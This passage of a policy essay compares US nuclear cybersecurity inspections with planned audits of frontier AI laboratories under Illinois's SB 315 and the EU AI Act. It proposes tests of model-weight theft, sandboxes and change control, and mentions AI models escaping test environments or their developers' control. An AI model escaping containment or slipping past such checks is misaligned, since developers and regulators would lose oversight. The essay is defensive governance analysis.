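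The European Commission is the only public authority among these checks already using binding powers. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked about cyber and physical protection, and how much access developers give to outside evaluators.

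Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests also cover whether models run in environments they cannot escape. But lawyers dispute whether the Commission can demand answers about testing, because the Act exempts research. If it cannot, the Commission could examine how a laboratory guards a finished model but not how it contains one under test.

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate models itself under Article 92 of the Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests alone most closely resemble the document requests that precede an NRC inspection.

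#### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Someone who works inside a laboratory for months could see things a visiting auditor would miss, such as a shared password or a shortcut around an approval. The NRC's cyber teams, by contrast, spend one week at a plant every three years. How much embedded evaluators can improve security depends largely on whether they may examine the storage and networks that hold the weights, or only the models' behaviour, and on whether they can publish criticism without the company's consent.

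### What to settle before the first audit

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could inspect the most capable AI systems, require audits and impose restrictions on levels of security. Afina and Lewis of Chatham House, a London policy institute, rejected the comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). That debate was about international control, whereas the NRC inspects companies under domestic law, so applying its cyber inspections to AI laboratories is a matter of inference.

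#### Start with a few milestones

The NRC began checking seven interim milestones in 2013, almost five years before full implementation was generally due. In Illinois, the whole framework is due on one day, with no interim milestones, but developers could set their own for 2027. A laboratory might first list every copy of its weights and everyone who can move one, cap outgoing traffic from the systems that store them, and try to connect to the internet from inside each test environment. An auditor could check all of this before anyone has agreed on how to assess the rest of the framework.

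*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the delay until 2028 gives developers, regulators and auditors enough time to prepare. The best use of that time would be to run trial audits, as the NRC did before its milestone inspections.

#### Agree on what counts as a failure

In 2025, twelve years after the inspections began, NRC inspectors and staff at the Beaver Valley plant still disagreed about how to evaluate particular security controls. AI auditors will have less guidance. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the audit under Illinois's SB 315 verifies whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. NRC inspectors also compare a plant with its own plan, but the NRC has approved that plan, whereas SB 315 does not require anyone to approve a developer's framework.

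A developer could write that it "restricts access to weights to authorised staff", and an auditor would find it hard to show that it had failed to do so. If it wrote instead that at most 20 people can export weights and that two others must approve each export, an auditor could check the logs for violations. Because a developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to do what it wrote, the law gives it a reason to choose the vague version. Some audits of the electricity grid have likewise given power companies a reason to be vague.

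A shared minimum standard would reduce the problem, because a developer could not avoid the risk of failure by promising less. The companies that signed the White House accord plan to meet to establish standards and best practices, and they could write the minimum standard there. NEI wrote a template that served this purpose for nuclear plants, and the NRC reviewed it before accepting it. AI developers would also need an independent reviewer.

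#### Give leniency an end date

The NRC was still excusing most cyber violations in 2015, more than two years after the milestone deadline. Some leniency will be reasonable in the first AI audits too, because developers and auditors will misread new requirements in good faith.

In Illinois, only the Attorney General can seek penalties in court for violations of a framework. The Attorney General could announce in advance that the state will not seek a penalty for a deviation found in 2028 if the developer reports it fully and corrects it within 90 days, and that this policy ends on 31 December. Auditors would still record every deviation. The state should probably exclude known thefts of model weights, since correcting the weakness does not recover the weights.

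### Who audits, and whether they attack

NRC inspectors depend on contractors for much of their knowledge of how attackers work, and SB 315 could produce a similar gap in expertise. It requires auditors to have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models", but does not specifically require anyone who knows how to break into a network. A firm could be very good at testing whether a model gives dangerous advice and still overlook a badly configured storage account.

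John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained that nothing in an earlier version of the state's AI bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor (WTTW News, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Legislators then clarified who could be one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a related objection to the White House accord, which relies on independent assessments but does not settle who checks the assessors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. The concern is still reasonable, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can avoid firms known for finding problems.

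Public agencies also need expertise, or they cannot tell a good audit from a bad one. Only 40 of the 140 people in the EU's AI Office worked on AI safety, according to a 2026 report by Pisonero Hernández. The Commission can also consult a scientific panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control, but most of the panel's members work in academia (European Commission). Judging whether a laboratory's network could keep out an intelligence service takes different experience.

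Auditors would also learn faster if they could compare cases, as NRC staff do at the Security Issues Forum, but confidentiality agreements could prevent this. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of AB 1405 would have let registered auditors share a client's information with another registered auditor for professional advice, or with organisations that review auditors' work. Exceptions like these would let auditors and reviewers notice when one audit firm accepts a control that another rejects.

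#### Trying to steal the weights

The NRC made its performance tests voluntary, and no plant is publicly known to have run one. An audit of an AI laboratory should include an attack test from the start.

A laboratory could store a dummy file the size of its real weights in the same kind of storage, with the same protections. Testers would start with an ordinary employee's account and try to get the file out. If the laboratory claims SL3, the test should use roughly ten experienced people, several months and $1 million, which would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered by the Illinois audits. The auditor would record whether the file left the network, by which route, and how long staff took to notice.

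The other two kinds of asset need different tests. Testers could submit a harmless but unauthorised change to the training software and see whether a reviewer catches it. In a test environment, they could run a program that tries every connection to the outside, including those the design documents describe as blocked, because the documents may be wrong.

Such tests are easier at a laboratory than at a nuclear plant because testers can attack many of the real systems, rather than a replica, without the risk of tripping a reactor. They could still interrupt an expensive training run or expose real secrets, so they would have to agree on limits beforehand. If a team of ten failed to break in, that would be only weak evidence that an intelligence service with a thousand people would fail too.

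### What to publish

The NRC never published how many violations it excused in the milestone inspections, and Illinois could make a similar mistake. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must report anonymous totals of safety incidents each year, but it does not have to include audit results. Each developer will publish its own redacted report, and developers may redact very different things.

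Publishing a few numbers from each audit would allow comparisons over time without helping an attacker much: how many deviations the auditor found, how many the state excused, how many were repeats from the previous year, and how many days staff took to detect the test attack. If the testers succeeded, the developer could fix the weakness before publishing the result and keep the attack route secret.

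Anonymous totals would protect AI laboratories less than they protect nuclear plants. The NRC can hide one plant's result among 55, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so readers could often guess which one had done badly. It would be simpler to publish results by company and delay them where necessary.

### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear plants isolate equipment that changes slowly, so findings from an inspection held every two or three years can still be reasonably accurate some months later. An AI laboratory connects thousands of computers, and its engineers change the software on them every day. At a hypothetical 20 changes a day, it would make 7,300 changes between annual audits, and any of them could give an attacker access to the model weights.

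A laboratory auditor should therefore spend less time checking how systems are configured at the time of the visit and more time checking how the company controls changes. For instance, the auditor could randomly sample the past year's changes and check who approved each one. Some checks could run continuously, such as an automatic alert whenever a test environment gains an internet connection.

An auditor can check computers at an AI laboratory more easily than an NRC inspector, who has to walk through a plant and open cabinets. A program can read the settings of every computer the laboratory manages, often in minutes, so the auditor doesn't need to sample 59 devices and estimate the rest. The auditor still has to look separately for computers outside the laboratory's management system, because the program will miss them.

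Isolation is also harder for a laboratory to accept. A reactor can generate electricity for months without anyone sending its safety controllers a message, but a laboratory earns money by answering customers' requests over the internet, and its researchers need to work with the models' weights to improve them. Copying the nuclear approach completely would stop much of the business. Isolation does work well for storing weights that nobody is using and for testing a model's hacking ability, which can be done on computers with no outside connection.

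The NRC's mild treatment of violations is also a poor model for security gaps that could let someone steal an AI model's weights. Corrective action can't undo the theft once someone has copied the weights, so a laboratory has more reason than a plant to stop work when it finds a serious gap. Requiring only a correction still makes sense for a plant's missed malware scan or a laboratory's missed access review.

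Finally, a nuclear plant cannot operate without a licence, and the NRC made each plant's cybersecurity plan a condition of its licence. The agency has mostly required corrections, but licensees know that their permission to operate depends on following the plan. Illinois has no comparable licence for AI developers. From 2027 a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers its ownership, addresses and contacts, not its security. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day.

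Fines are a weak substitute for the NRC's power over a licence. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would earn back the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation in about 26 minutes. The European Commission can impose up to 3 percent of annual turnover, according to Euractiv, or $600 million for the same company. The AI Act also allows the Commission to restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn, which comes closest to the NRC's power. But this only controls access to the EU market, so a laboratory could withdraw a model from Europe and keep the weights on the same poorly protected computers.
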